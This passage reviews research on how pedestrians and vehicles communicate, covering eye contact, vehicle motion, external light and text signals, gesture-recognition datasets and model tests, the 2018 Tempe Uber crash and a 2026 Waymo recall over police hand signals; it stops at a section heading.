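People tend to believe they rely on eye contact more than this. AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, asked 357 people online whether they try to make eye contact with the driver at a crosswalk without lights, and 66 per cent said yes. The participants then looked at photographs of a car taken from 5 to 30 metres away in nine kinds of lighting. Half the participants had to say whether there was a driver, and the other half where the driver was looking.

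At 15 metres, 91 per cent of the answers about the driver's gaze were "I can't see", and at 5 metres 60 per cent still were. When people gave a definite answer about gaze, they were right only 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The share of people who believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen and make eye contact fell from 79 per cent before the test to 53 per cent afterwards.

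Still photographs in a web browser contain less detail than the view from a kerb, so the true distances are probably somewhat longer. But a car at 50 km/h covers 15 metres in 1.1 seconds and needs 12 metres to stop even under hard braking. By the time a pedestrian could see the driver's eyes, it would be almost too late for eye contact to affect what either of them does. At 10 km/h the car takes more than five seconds to cover 15 metres, which leaves time to respond to a glance. This fits the expectation that eye contact plays a larger part in car parks and shared streets than on main roads.

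A driver can also see a pedestrian's face much better than she can see his, because she is usually out in the open. AlAdawy and colleagues cite a 2015 field experiment by Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier in which drivers were more likely to stop at a crosswalk for a pedestrian who met their gaze than for one who looked over their heads. They suggest that seeking eye contact works as a social signal even when the pedestrian cannot see whether the driver returns it. If so, a pedestrian's gaze is part of the feedback between the two, because it makes the driver more likely to brake, and the braking makes her more likely to cross.

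*Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) reports that, in earlier field studies, pedestrians nodded and gestured to clarify their intentions after a misunderstanding or to thank a driver. Signals that people use only after misunderstandings will be rare in any count of ordinary encounters, however useful they are.

*Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* describes a study in which 67 pedestrians or groups met a car that seemed to have no driver. They generally behaved as they would with any other car, unless it did something reckless such as braking late. According to AlAdawy and colleagues, 80 per cent of the pedestrians interviewed had noticed that the driver was missing, though it is unclear when. In another study, where a dummy steering wheel made it look as if nobody was driving, many pedestrians said they would not cross without confirmation that somebody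 had seen them. I expect the first study to be the better guide to pedestrians' trajectories, because it recorded what people did rather than what they said they would do.

### What people read from a car's movement

Lee, Madigan and colleagues cite studies in which changes of speed, stopping behaviour and inching forward at intersections mattered more than explicit signals. One reason is that braking gives the pedestrian more time to cross, while flashing the headlights does not. A car 30 metres away arrives in 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h, but in 5.4 seconds if it has already slowed to 20 km/h. Even if the driver then changed his mind and accelerated at 2 metres per second squared, the car would take 3.4 seconds, roughly the time it takes to walk across one lane. Early braking therefore gives the pedestrian a safety margin as well as information, and she can use it without trusting the driver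 completely.

Stopping short works in a similar way, because the car would have to cover the remaining gap to reach her. Creeping forward reduces the gap, and she can take it as a sign that the driver means to go first.

Braking is an ambiguous signal because cars slow down for many reasons. At the Leeds intersection, 116 of the 200 vehicles slowed for other traffic, and only 59 slowed for the pedestrian being observed.

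Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, tested whether pedestrians can tell if a car is braking for them or for a queue ahead. Thirty participants wore virtual-reality headsets and stood beside a single lane, with a queue at a red light further along the road. As one car drove past the participant to join the queue, a second car, 40 metres behind it and travelling at 48 km/h, began to brake. In 80 per cent of the trials, the second car stopped 3 metres before the participant's path. In the rest, it braked more gently, drove past the participant and joined the queue.

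The two kinds of braking look alike at first. At these deceleration rates, the two cars would be less than half a metre apart after one second and 1.8 metres apart after two. The gently braking car would pass the pedestrian after 3.8 seconds, still travelling at about 27 km/h.

In over 40 per cent of trials, participants crossed as soon as the gap opened, before they could have learned much from the car's braking. When the car gave no signal, they waited and then set off while it was between 39 and 6 metres away in 21 per cent of the trials in which it was stopping for them and 11 per cent of those in which it was not. People could therefore tell from the car's movement whether it was stopping, but not reliably. In another 35 per cent of the yielding trials, they wanted more evidence and waited until the car had stopped or nearly stopped.

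### Replacing the driver's signals

In other blocks of the same experiment, the second car had an eHMI that either flashed the headlights three times or showed a slowly pulsing cyan band of light around the windscreen. Each signal came on whenever the car braked, including for the red light, and nobody explained the signals to the participants. The table gives the share of trials in which people set off while the car was between 39 and 6 metres away.

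| | No signal | Light band | Flashing headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stopping for the pedestrian | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| Car braking for the traffic light | 11% | 7% | 17% |

The light band made no significant difference. Flashing headlights made people cross earlier, whether or not the car was going to stop, and led to more collisions than the band did. Drivers in the UK commonly flash their headlights to yield, although this is not a legally accepted signal, so participants already had an idea of what it meant. The survey *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* also reports that pedestrians understood flashing headlights better than light bands.

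Pedestrians can trust a signal more than its reliability justifies. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants got used to an external human-machine interface (eHMI) that meant the car was yielding. When the car then showed the signal without yielding, about 30 per cent of them collided with it. In their own experiment, people became more cautious as the trials went on and stopped basing their decisions on the signal alone.

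In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) had 40 people take three roles in virtual reality: pedestrian, driver and cyclist. Each met automated cars with and without a cyan light band, in surroundings with varying amounts of distraction. With the band, perceived safety rose from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to 3, and trust from 2.97 to 3.72 out of 5. The band had no significant effect on when pedestrians stepped into the road. A cyclist crossing their path did delay them, raising the average time before they entered the street from 14.4 to 18.1 seconds.

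The light band did affect drivers' timing. In their scenario, three cars were deadlocked at an intersection without signs because German traffic rules required each to wait for another. Participants entered the intersection after 13.8 seconds with the light band, compared with 15.1 seconds without it. The pedestrians had no such deadlock to resolve, which may be why the same light changed their feelings but not their timing.

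That experiment could not measure misplaced trust because every automated car in it yielded. The introductory text also told participants that the strip would blink when the car meant to let them cross. Some participants complained that the signal came too late to help, so an earlier one might have affected pedestrians more.

### Two lanes with different signs

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, studied streets where a pedestrian has to deal with more than one car. Forty-five participants aged 20 to 28 stood in a virtual street with two lanes of automated cars ahead of them. The cars moved at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart, and only those in one lane yielded. The cars in each lane either had no eHMI, displayed a text about the car ("Braking" or "Driving"), or displayed an instruction to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop").

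The right-hand column below gives the average time between the pedestrian leaving the near lane's conflict point and a car reaching it. Ye and colleagues count a gap of less than 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict.

| Cars with an eHMI | Wait before crossing (s) | Safety margin, near lane (s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 2.6 |
| Near lane only | 7.6 to 8.9 | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| Far lane only | 9.1 to 9.5 | 2.0 |
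| Both lanes | 13.4 to 15.0 | 1.2 to 1.9 |

A sign in one lane made people decide faster and leave a smaller margin. With signs in both lanes, they waited longer than with no signs, and their margins were still smaller.

Text that described the car was more distracting, but text that gave an instruction was more misleading. When only the far lane had signs, participants spent 34 per cent of their time looking at cars on those in the far lane if the text described the car and 27 per cent if it gave an instruction, compared with 17 per cent without signs. In the trials where the far car yielded and the near one did not, "Walk" on the far car misled 24 of the 45 participants, while "Braking" misled 5.

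Ye and colleagues inferred that pedestrians had been misled if they spent unusually little time looking at the non-yielding cars and waiting, but some of them may simply have decided quickly. The pedestrians labelled as misled also had more serious conflicts in the near lane, which makes the label more credible. A human driver's wave has the same weakness as "Walk", since the driver can only promise what his own car will do.

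### What headsets and hidden drivers can measure

Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 620 publications to see whether research on eHMIs is converging. They found that researchers agree eHMIs should use simple visual cues that make the car's intent clear, and should describe what the car is doing rather than tell pedestrians what to do. The results from the two-lane street support this advice with respect to misplaced trust. Researchers still disagree about whether automated cars need an eHMI at all. Tran and colleagues did not pool the effects, because studies used the same labels for different measures and ranged from headset experiments to tests on real roads.

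Virtual reality studies of eHMIs tend to give clear, positive results, while studies using physical prototypes and cars with a hidden driver give more mixed ones. Camara and colleagues described a similar split in 2020, with one study finding that pedestrians largely fall back on habits learned with ordinary cars and another finding that an eHMI makes people feel calmer and safer.

With a virtual-reality headset, researchers can repeat an encounter exactly, change one thing at a time and have a car fail to yield without hurting anybody, but they cannot reproduce the danger. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues excluded one participant whom the car had hit in 17 of the 18 trials in which it was braking for the traffic light, behaviour that would be unrealistic on a real street. Participants also crossed up to 90 times within an hour, which gave them plenty of practice with one particular car. Differences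 between conditions may carry over to the street, but collision rates almost certainly do not. The samples are also narrow, since nobody in the three eHMI experiments above was older than 36.

Researchers can hide a car's driver to study how people who are actually trying to cross a road respond to a car that looks empty. This method is good for finding out what changes when pedestrians see no driver. It is much less useful for learning how they would respond to the way an automated car drives, because a person is still driving, with human habits of slowing and waiting, and researchers cannot safely have the car ignore pedestrians.

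### Is movement enough?

These findings may mean that movement gives a predictor nearly all the information it needs. Explicit signals were rare at all six roadside sites, pedestrians can seldom see the driver's eyes in time, and people coped with a car that seemed to have no driver. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces*, a review, describes a field study in which pedestrians were more likely to rely on the distance between passing cars and the general surroundings than on an eHMI. If so, a predictor that receives accurate positions many times a second loses little by ignoring gestures and gaze, and its failures at the kerb come from how it uses the motion data it already has.

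The other reading is that the rare signal decides the hardest cases, in which both sides have stopped and motion gives no further information until somebody gives way. The gestures that follow misunderstandings and the drivers who got out of the deadlock sooner support this, although the deadlock involved no pedestrians.

Signals such as waves could be rare and still matter when they occur. Suppose that pedestrians and drivers settle 980 of 1,000 encounters through movement and 15 of the remaining 20 with a wave. A predictor that cannot use the wave would do only slightly worse on average, but a car relying on it would get stuck about three times a day if it had 200 encounters a day. Most of these failures would cause delays rather than injuries, since everybody has already stopped, but a car that misreads a wave and drives off could injure someone.

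The roadside counts do not show how large that remainder is, because the figures Lee, Madigan and colleagues published combine the approach and the crossing. A gesture that broke a deadlock is therefore counted the same way as a thank-you. To separate the two, observers would have to record who was moving when someone raised a hand and who went next.

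## Why gestures and eye contact are hard to encode

A woman standing at the kerb gestures with her hand to the driver of a car that has slowed almost to a stop in front of her. She may mean "after you" and stay where she is, or mean "thank you" and be about to walk in front of the car. Her recorded position has not changed over the last two seconds in either case, so a predictor that receives only positions gives the same forecast for both. The table lists information that could distinguish the two meanings.

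| | "After you" | "Thank you" |
|---|---|---|
| Her arm | Swings sideways at chest or hip height | Goes up to about head height |
| Her feet | Stay on the kerb | Start to move |
| The car | Has slowed, but may still go | Has given way |
| What she believes | The driver is waiting to see what she does | The driver has seen her and will wait |
| What the car should do | Go | Stay |

The arm movements come from a list in *Gesture Matters* (Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat, 2026), which draws on earlier studies of pedestrians and traffic police.

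### A few pixels for about a second

In a camera image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a hand 10 centimetres across takes up about 6 pixels at a distance of 30 metres. The whole person is about 100 pixels tall.

Gestures are easy to miss even at close range. Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition*, tested GPT-4o, a vision-language model, on clips from the JAAD dataset. In 23 clips a pedestrian gestured towards the car, in 23 somebody only looked at it, and in 23 nobody did either. The model had to decide whether there was a gesture meant for the car, or answer that it was unsure. It was right on only 2 of the 23 gesture clips. It also failed on 26 of the other 46, mostly because it answered that it was unsure.

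Tran, Yu and colleagues then watched the clips to find out why. In 16 of the 21 gesture clips that the model got wrong or was unsure about, the gesture was subtle and quick. People raised a hand at waist height, where it blended into their clothes, or waved while holding a shopping bag. Some only nodded. The dataset's labels included one nod that the researcher could not find after repeated viewing. All these people were within about 10 metres of the car.

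Converting the image into a skeleton loses more detail. The software Mahdi and colleagues used marks 17 points on the body, and the last point on each arm is the wrist. A palm turned towards the driver and a palm turned towards the pedestrian can therefore give the same skeleton, although one usually means "stop" and the other "come on". In *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs*, Clérigo, Schrapel and colleagues (2026) track 26 points on the hand alone, but the pedestrian has to wear a headset.

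A car also has little time to observe a movement before it must react. In TPGR, a dataset of traffic police gestures, the labels deliberately start late so that models see more of each gesture before classifying it. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey, criticises this approach because it trains models to recognise gestures late. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres during a half-second delay.

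### Few examples, and fewer labels

Gestures appear in 23 of JAAD's 346 videos (7 per cent), even though the dataset is a collection of encounters with pedestrians. They are far rarer in ordinary driving, so researchers have mostly asked people to act them out.

For *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues had five people in motion-capture suits direct imaginary traffic, with coloured markers in place of cars. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) introduced two small video sets, ATG and ITGI. *Visual Hand Gesture Recognition with Deep Learning* (2025) lists a Police Gesture Dataset, which may be the same recordings as TPGR under another name. *Do Pedestrians Pay Attention?* (2021) introduced LOOK, which labels eye contact in images from two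 driving datasets and from a small robot on a university campus.

| Dataset | Size | What it shows | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCG (Wiederer and colleagues) | 250 sequences, 140 minutes | Actors directing traffic, as 3D skeletons without video | Stop, go, clear or inactive, at every moment |
| TPGR | 132,831 frames | Traffic police gestures on video | The gesture in each frame, with a delay |
| Police Gesture Dataset | 21 videos, 3,354 gestures | Traffic police gestures on video | The gesture |
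| WIVW | Over 1,000 videos | Pedestrian gestures, some outdoors and some in virtual reality | Nine meanings, 18 movements |
| ATG | 8 clips of 1 to 4 seconds | One actor in a room | Written descriptions and the gesture |
| ITGI | 18 videos of 8 seconds to 2 minutes | Police directing traffic during a bike race, filmed from a car | None |
| JAAD | 346 clips, 23 with gestures to the car | Real encounters with pedestrians | Pedestrians' behaviour, including looking and gestures |
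| LOOK | 13,048 images, about 8,000 pedestrians | Streets and a campus in four cities | Whether the person is looking towards the camera |

To learn how a wave relates to what happens in the next few seconds, a predictor needs recordings of the gesture, the path that followed and the car's response. Among the labelled datasets in the table, only JAAD clearly includes all three, and it has 23 examples.

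Labelling more data would take a lot of time. In *Recognizing Co-Speech Gestures in-the-Wild*, Hegde, Prajwal and Zisserman (2026) had annotators watch 161,828 short clips of people giving lectures and interviews, to find gestures that depict a particular word. Software had already discarded clips with no visible hands or too little movement, but the annotators found such a gesture in only 12 per cent of the clips they watched. The search took about 1,000 hours, and marking where each gesture starts and ends took another 500.

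### The same movement with opposite meanings

Mahdi and colleagues trained a classifier on 180 outdoor clips from the WIVW recordings, sorted into "stop", "go", "thank and greet" and "no gesture". Using 76 measurements of the skeleton, such as each hand's speed and average height, it classified 87 per cent of the test clips correctly. The reported percentages fit a test set of 54 clips, so 47 were right. A version without the five measurements of hand movement, which used only the positions of 17 body points and three distances between them, got 45 right. "Stop" was the hardest class, at 71 per cent, because it overlaps with thanking and waving on.

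These were easy conditions. Each clip showed one person from the front, and Mahdi and colleagues cut out the frames before and after the gesture. They also left out gestures that did not fit their definitions, including a "Stop it!" signal in which the arm waves from side to side. In their list, a side-to-side swing means giving way, so a person can use nearly the same movement to order a driver to stop or to invite him to go.

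An accuracy of 87 per cent leaves a car with a hard decision. Suppose a classifier tells "after you" from "thank you" correctly 87 per cent of the time, and its answer for the woman at the kerb is "after you". If both meanings were equally likely beforehand, there is a 13 per cent chance that she is about to cross. But people have more reason to say thanks once a car has slowed for them. If four in five waves in that situation are thanks, the chance is

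$$P(\text{thanks}\mid\text{answer "after you"})=\frac{0.8\times0.13}{0.8\times0.13+0.2\times0.87}\approx0.37$$

The planner in the 100 encounters drove on only when the chance of the pedestrian crossing was below 10 per cent. To get below that threshold, the car would need more evidence from the pedestrian's feet and gaze and from its own braking.

Traffic control gestures also differ between countries, as Wiederer and colleagues note. They taught their actors standard European signals, based on German rules. There is some overlap, and Mahdi and colleagues point to a stop signal from Beijing that resembles one in the WIVW set. Even within one country, people vary. Clérigo and colleagues asked 124 people, nearly all of them through a Portuguese questionnaire, which of nine gestures they would use with the spoken command "Car, slow down". Eighty per cent chose the downward hand movement designed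 for it, and ten people chose one designed to mean "go back". The participants were choosing a movement for a given meaning, whereas a car has to infer the meaning from the movement. A movement that most people would choose for "slow down" may still mean something else most of the times a car sees it.

### Who the wave is for

A pedestrian who waves toward a car may be waving at a friend across the street or at the driver behind it. The meaning of a traffic officer's gesture also depends on where the driver is. Outstretched arms mean "stop" to drivers facing the officer and "go" to drivers on the crossing road. Wiederer and colleagues therefore rotated each recording into the viewpoint of every car involved, which turned 250 sequences into 550, each labeled for its viewpoint.

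This works in a studio where the position of every imaginary car is known. On a street, the car has to use an image taken from a distance to estimate how far the person has turned. *Fast Real-Time Pipeline for Robust Arm Gesture Recognition* (2025) tests whether a recogniser can still identify eight arm signals when people have turned 15, 30 or 45 degrees away. It does not establish whether someone who has turned 45 degrees is still signalling to the car.

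*Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) proposes adding microphones, because whistles and sirens can help link an officer's signal to a particular vehicle, but a pedestrian's wave usually has no accompanying sound.

### What each side believes the other has seen

A pedestrian who waves to thank a driver thinks the driver has given way. If she has not noticed the car slowing, her raised hand is more likely a request to stop or a greeting to someone else. If she means "after you", she thinks the driver has seen her and is waiting for her to decide. To interpret the wave, a predictor would need to estimate what she has noticed, and position and pose give only indirect evidence of that.

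Eye-contact labels help a little. A network trained on the LOOK dataset can detect that somebody is facing the camera. But a person can look towards a car without registering that it is braking, or may have noticed the car earlier and looked away. In the virtual-reality experiment with automated shuttles, a yes-or-no label for looking at a shuttle did not improve the forecast.

A pedestrian's gestures depend on whether she thinks the car can understand them. Mahdi and colleagues cite a virtual-reality study by Epke, Kooijman and de Winter in which pedestrians gestured in 70 per cent of encounters with automated vehicles, compared with about 5 per cent at the roadside sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich. The car in that study could respond through an eHMI, and participants preferred this two-way version. They probably gestured so often partly because the experiment was about gestures, but recordings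 of encounters with human drivers may still be a poor guide to how often people will signal to a car that responds. Bossen and colleagues raise the same question and assume, for now, that people will treat an automated vehicle as they treat a driver.

### Naming a gesture and acting on it

A system can correctly identify a raised palm and still fail to respond to it appropriately. Vision-language models perform differently on tests of these two abilities.

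Bossen and colleagues tested three models small enough to run offline: VideoLLaMA2, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2. They used the eight ATG clips, in which one actor stands against a white wall, 1 to 2 metres from the camera. The models received eight frames at a time, about a quarter of a second of video. None had been trained specifically for the task.

In one part, the models described the gesture in response to five prompts, which ranged from no text to a statement that the model was an automated vehicle whose answer would guide real-time driving decisions. Software scored how similar each description was to a reference written by a licensed driver who knew the intended gesture. Descriptions by other licensed drivers averaged 0.54 and those by the models 0.44 to 0.50, so the measure hardly separated people from models.

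Sorting the gestures into nine classes separated them clearly. The F1 score below combines the share of the model's answers in a class that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed drivers, from their descriptions | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Two of the models hardly distinguished between the gestures. Qwen2 answered "stop" for 56 of the 62 segments, and VideoLLaMA2 answered "hail" for 53. The drivers' score shows that a quarter of a second contains little information about a gesture. One driver described part of the "reverse" clip as a signal to stop or slow down, as did Qwen2 and VideoLLaMA2.

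*SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, August 2026) followed this up with a stronger model and a test that measures the two abilities separately. The test combined 600 photographs of six hand gestures with eight written scenarios. The model had to name the gesture and choose the right response from five options: stop at once, slow down or pay attention, get help, do nothing, or check because the evidence is unclear. An open palm calls for an immediate stop on a lane with moving traffic, attention at a crosswalk where a car has already stopped, and no response in a living room.

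GPT-4o named the gesture correctly 98.4 per cent of the time but chose the right response only 53.3 per cent of the time. In 20.4 per cent of cases it recognised the gesture but failed to call for action when action was needed, a more dangerous error than the false alarms it raised in 2.9 per cent. When Kim and colleagues replaced the photograph with a written name and description of the gesture's shape, the score for choosing the right response rose only to 56.2 per cent, so better visual recognition would have helped very little.

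Always giving each gesture's most common correct answer, regardless of the scenario, would score 62.5 per cent. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since one can only find the most common answers from the benchmark itself. The answers are also debatable, because Kim and colleagues settled them by discussion within a small group. The benchmark has only 48 combinations of gesture and scenario, and nobody measured how well other people would do on it. The five models averaged 28.8 per cent in the crosswalk scenario, but Kim and colleagues concede that a still image cannot rule out that the stopped car will pull away.

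The GPT-4o version in that test dates from August 2024, so the scores are a weak guide to the best models of late 2026. Hegde and colleagues tested a newer model, Gemini-3.5, which distinguished video clips with a meaningful gesture from clips with incidental hand movement 67.3 per cent of the time, against 50 for guessing. A much smaller network that they trained for this task reached 75.8 per cent. It did better with ten seconds of video of the speaker than with four, because it learned how the person usually moves. A car at 50 km/h would have to start recording a pedestrian from about 140 metres away to get ten seconds of video.

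As of December 2026, recognising a clear pose in a good photograph is close to solved, but general-purpose models still have difficulty telling deliberate gestures from incidental ones in video. Choosing the right response was a separate weakness in the latest model tested on that task. However, Hegde and colleagues did not film people in traffic, and SafeGesture contains no video.

### Language models in place of pedestrians

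Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study*, tested whether a vision-language model can stand in for a pedestrian interpreting a car's behaviour. Twenty people crossed in front of a real automated car, which drove at up to 20 km/h in a closed-off area and either stopped about 3 metres before them or kept going. The car had a strip that lit up green or red, a display with animated eyes that looked at the pedestrian or away, or no external human-machine interface (eHMI). Gui and colleagues then created 20 personas, each a model instructed to respond as one of the participants would, and gave them the same task on video.

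The two groups' average crossing times were 5.25 and 5.07 seconds. The personas' behaviour fell within the range of the human responses, and their trust ratings were similar. The personas were consistently more confident than the people, varied less, and missed some of the subtler non-verbal cues.

The match in averages is weaker evidence than it looks. If half the people took 3.5 seconds and half took 7, their average would be 5.25, the same as for a persona that always took 5.25. A car has to handle people who hesitate halfway or step out late, and the personas fell short on this behavior. Gui and colleagues recommend the personas for preparing field studies and supplementing human data. A simulator that used them as pedestrians would probably make crossings look more orderly than they are.

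### From a gesture to a forecast

Bossen and colleagues distinguish what a person intends to do (self-intention) from what they intend someone else to do (cross-intention). A trajectory predictor forecasts only self-intention. A woman who signals "after you" to a driver expresses both, because she will wait and wants the driver to go. A police officer's signal is almost entirely about what other people should do. Because the officer stands still, a predictor can forecast his path with zero error without representing his instruction.

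A car therefore needs the gesture both in its predictor, to forecast the woman's path, and in its planner, as a request it may have to refuse. Predictors with a pose input, such as *Social-Transmotion* and the one in *MUSCLE-NET*, could in principle learn that a certain arm movement comes before crossing, but they have too few recorded gestures to learn from. Mahdi and colleagues' classifier outputs a label but makes no forecast.

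The prototype by Clérigo and colleagues connects gestures only to the planner. A headset recognises the pedestrian's gesture or spoken command and sends it to the car by radio. The car checks whether the request is safe, and the headset shows whether the car has accepted it. This avoids several of the obstacles, since the pedestrian addresses the car deliberately and gets an answer, but it works only for people who wear the headset.

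Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025) leave gestures out of the system they describe in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*. The system uses distances and speeds to predict who will go first and to decide when the car should display a message. Trained on 275 real encounters, it classified pedestrians' choices with about 95 per cent accuracy, which supports the view that road users settle most encounters through movement. It can detect a deadlock in which both sides prefer to yield and display a message, but it cannot take a pedestrian's wave as input.

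### Learning it all from driving video

Developers of end-to-end systems argue that gestures and eye contact need no separate code. Their networks turn camera video directly into steering and braking, so a wave doesn't have to be converted into a label. If the drivers in the recordings stopped for raised palms and moved off when waved through, the network can learn to imitate them. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, presents its second-generation system this way, and GMT8 Press quotes the claim that it "requires no data labeling" and loses no information.

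This is a good answer to the shortage of labels and the loss of detail in a skeleton, and it may also solve the shortage of examples. According to ArenaEV's *VW to be the launch customer of XPeng's new VLA 2.0*, XPeng trained on 100 million driving clips. If one clip in a thousand contained a gesture to the car, that would be 100,000 examples, against 23 in JAAD. XPeng says the system can recognise hand gestures. Tesla's release notes, quoted in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.2.1 recognizes hand gestures and proceeds a red light* (2025), list "human gestures" among the things that a sharper vision component handles better.

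Neither company gives an error rate with its statement. Tesla's system also drives under supervision, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a driver who watches continuously and remains responsible. If the driver takes over before the car misreads a signal, no one sees the mistake it would have made.

The main objection is that a network trained to imitate drivers may not learn to respond to gestures. Bossen and colleagues give the example of an officer who waves cars through while the light is green. The driver goes, and the recording does not show which of the two signals he followed. If officer and light agree in 95 per cent of such recordings, a network that ignores the officer fails only in the other 5 per cent, which are the cases where the officer is needed. Similarly, with the wave at the kerb, a driver may go because the woman waved him on or because she stepped back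 at the same moment, and a network can imitate him perfectly from her step back alone.

A test with matched scenes could show whether a car reads gestures, which more driving footage would not. On a closed track, an actor would stand at the same kerb at the same moment in every trial, and only the gesture would change: "after you", "thank you", a wave to somebody behind the car, or no gesture. A car that reads gestures should move off promptly only for "after you", while one that goes by positions would behave the same way in all four cases. Further trials would set an officer's signals against the traffic light. Bossen's master's thesis is a step towards this, with a set of acted videos of conflicting authorities called Act-CANG. Human drivers should take the same test, because the licensed drivers in the 2025 test often disagreed with the reference.

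A test of how a car responds to gestures would have to count wrongly moving off separately from wrongly staying put, since moving off can kill somebody and staying put usually causes a delay of a few seconds. About 300 trials without the car wrongly moving off would be needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate of that mistake is below 1 per cent. Each country where the gestures differ would need a new set of trials.

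## What driverless cars in service show

Driverless taxis meet pedestrians and traffic police every day, and in the United States their operators must report crashes and safety defects to the government. These reports describe what the car did, but only occasionally what its software had forecast. The most complete account of a failed forecast concerns a 2018 accident involving a prototype with a person behind the wheel.

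### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her and predicted her path. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact.

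The software sorted everything it detected into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It predicted an object's path from a typical goal for its class and its tracking history, the positions already recorded for it. The software normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following the lane. It assigned no goal to "other" objects and predicted that they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its tracking history and started again.

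| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and following the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
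| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

The pedestrian was crossing the road throughout, but the software never predicted that she would keep crossing. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible. The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The car hit her at 39 mph. The person behind the wheel had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

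The software also had a rule that gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict that a pedestrian would cross elsewhere, but only from her observed speed and direction, and only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian, so the rule did not cause the wrong forecasts. But if it had recognised her halfway through her crossing, it would have had neither a goal nor a history from which to predict her next step.

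A correct forecast 2.5 seconds before impact could still have saved the pedestrian. The car was then about 48 metres from the point of impact, and the software predicted that she would follow the left lane. The software was allowed to brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, building up at 5 metres per second cubed, which would have stopped the car in about 42 metres. Given an unbroken track, the constant-velocity rule would have shown her continuing across the road, without a model of negotiation between road users. Most benchmarks could not reveal the fault, because they give the predictor complete tracks with the correct class attached.

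Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's tracking history when the object's class changes. The company told investigators that the new version would have recognised the woman and begun to brake more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019).

### A hand signal obeyed and then lost

On 19 November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed two recalls with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). One concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to the regulator's notice, as summarised by the Chinese outlet 界面 (Jiemian) in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a car could stop for an officer's hand signal and then fail to stay stopped. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with software older than the release of 17 September 2026. Rivers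 (2026) gives the same number in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* and takes it to be the whole fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press report that gave the number as 3,871.

The recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, and then something briefly hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished installing the update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. The update is meant to make the cars respond better to manual commands at intersections, but Waymo did not explain in its statement which part of the software changed.

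On this account, the car recognised the gesture, since it stopped, but did not treat the instruction as still in force once the person who gave it was out of view. A human driver who has been told to wait keeps waiting when a van pulls in front of the officer. A classifier scored on short, trimmed clips, like the one by Mahdi and colleagues, could get every gesture right and still have this fault, because the clips end before a car would have to decide how long to wait. A trajectory predictor with one second of history, as in Waymo's public dataset, has no record of a signal given three seconds ago.

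Faults in several different parts of the software could have made the car move off in the same way. The perception software may have dropped the officer from the scene, much as Uber's dropped the woman's track. Or the car may have kept a record of the officer, but the planner let the order to stop lapse. Or the predictor may have wrongly forecast that the crossing traffic would hold back.

In an earlier investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo about cars that failed to obey people authorised to direct traffic, including crossing guards. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan raises a harder case, in which someone who is not an officer waves the car through a red light. A system that obeys every clear gesture would run the light.

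### A signal made by driving

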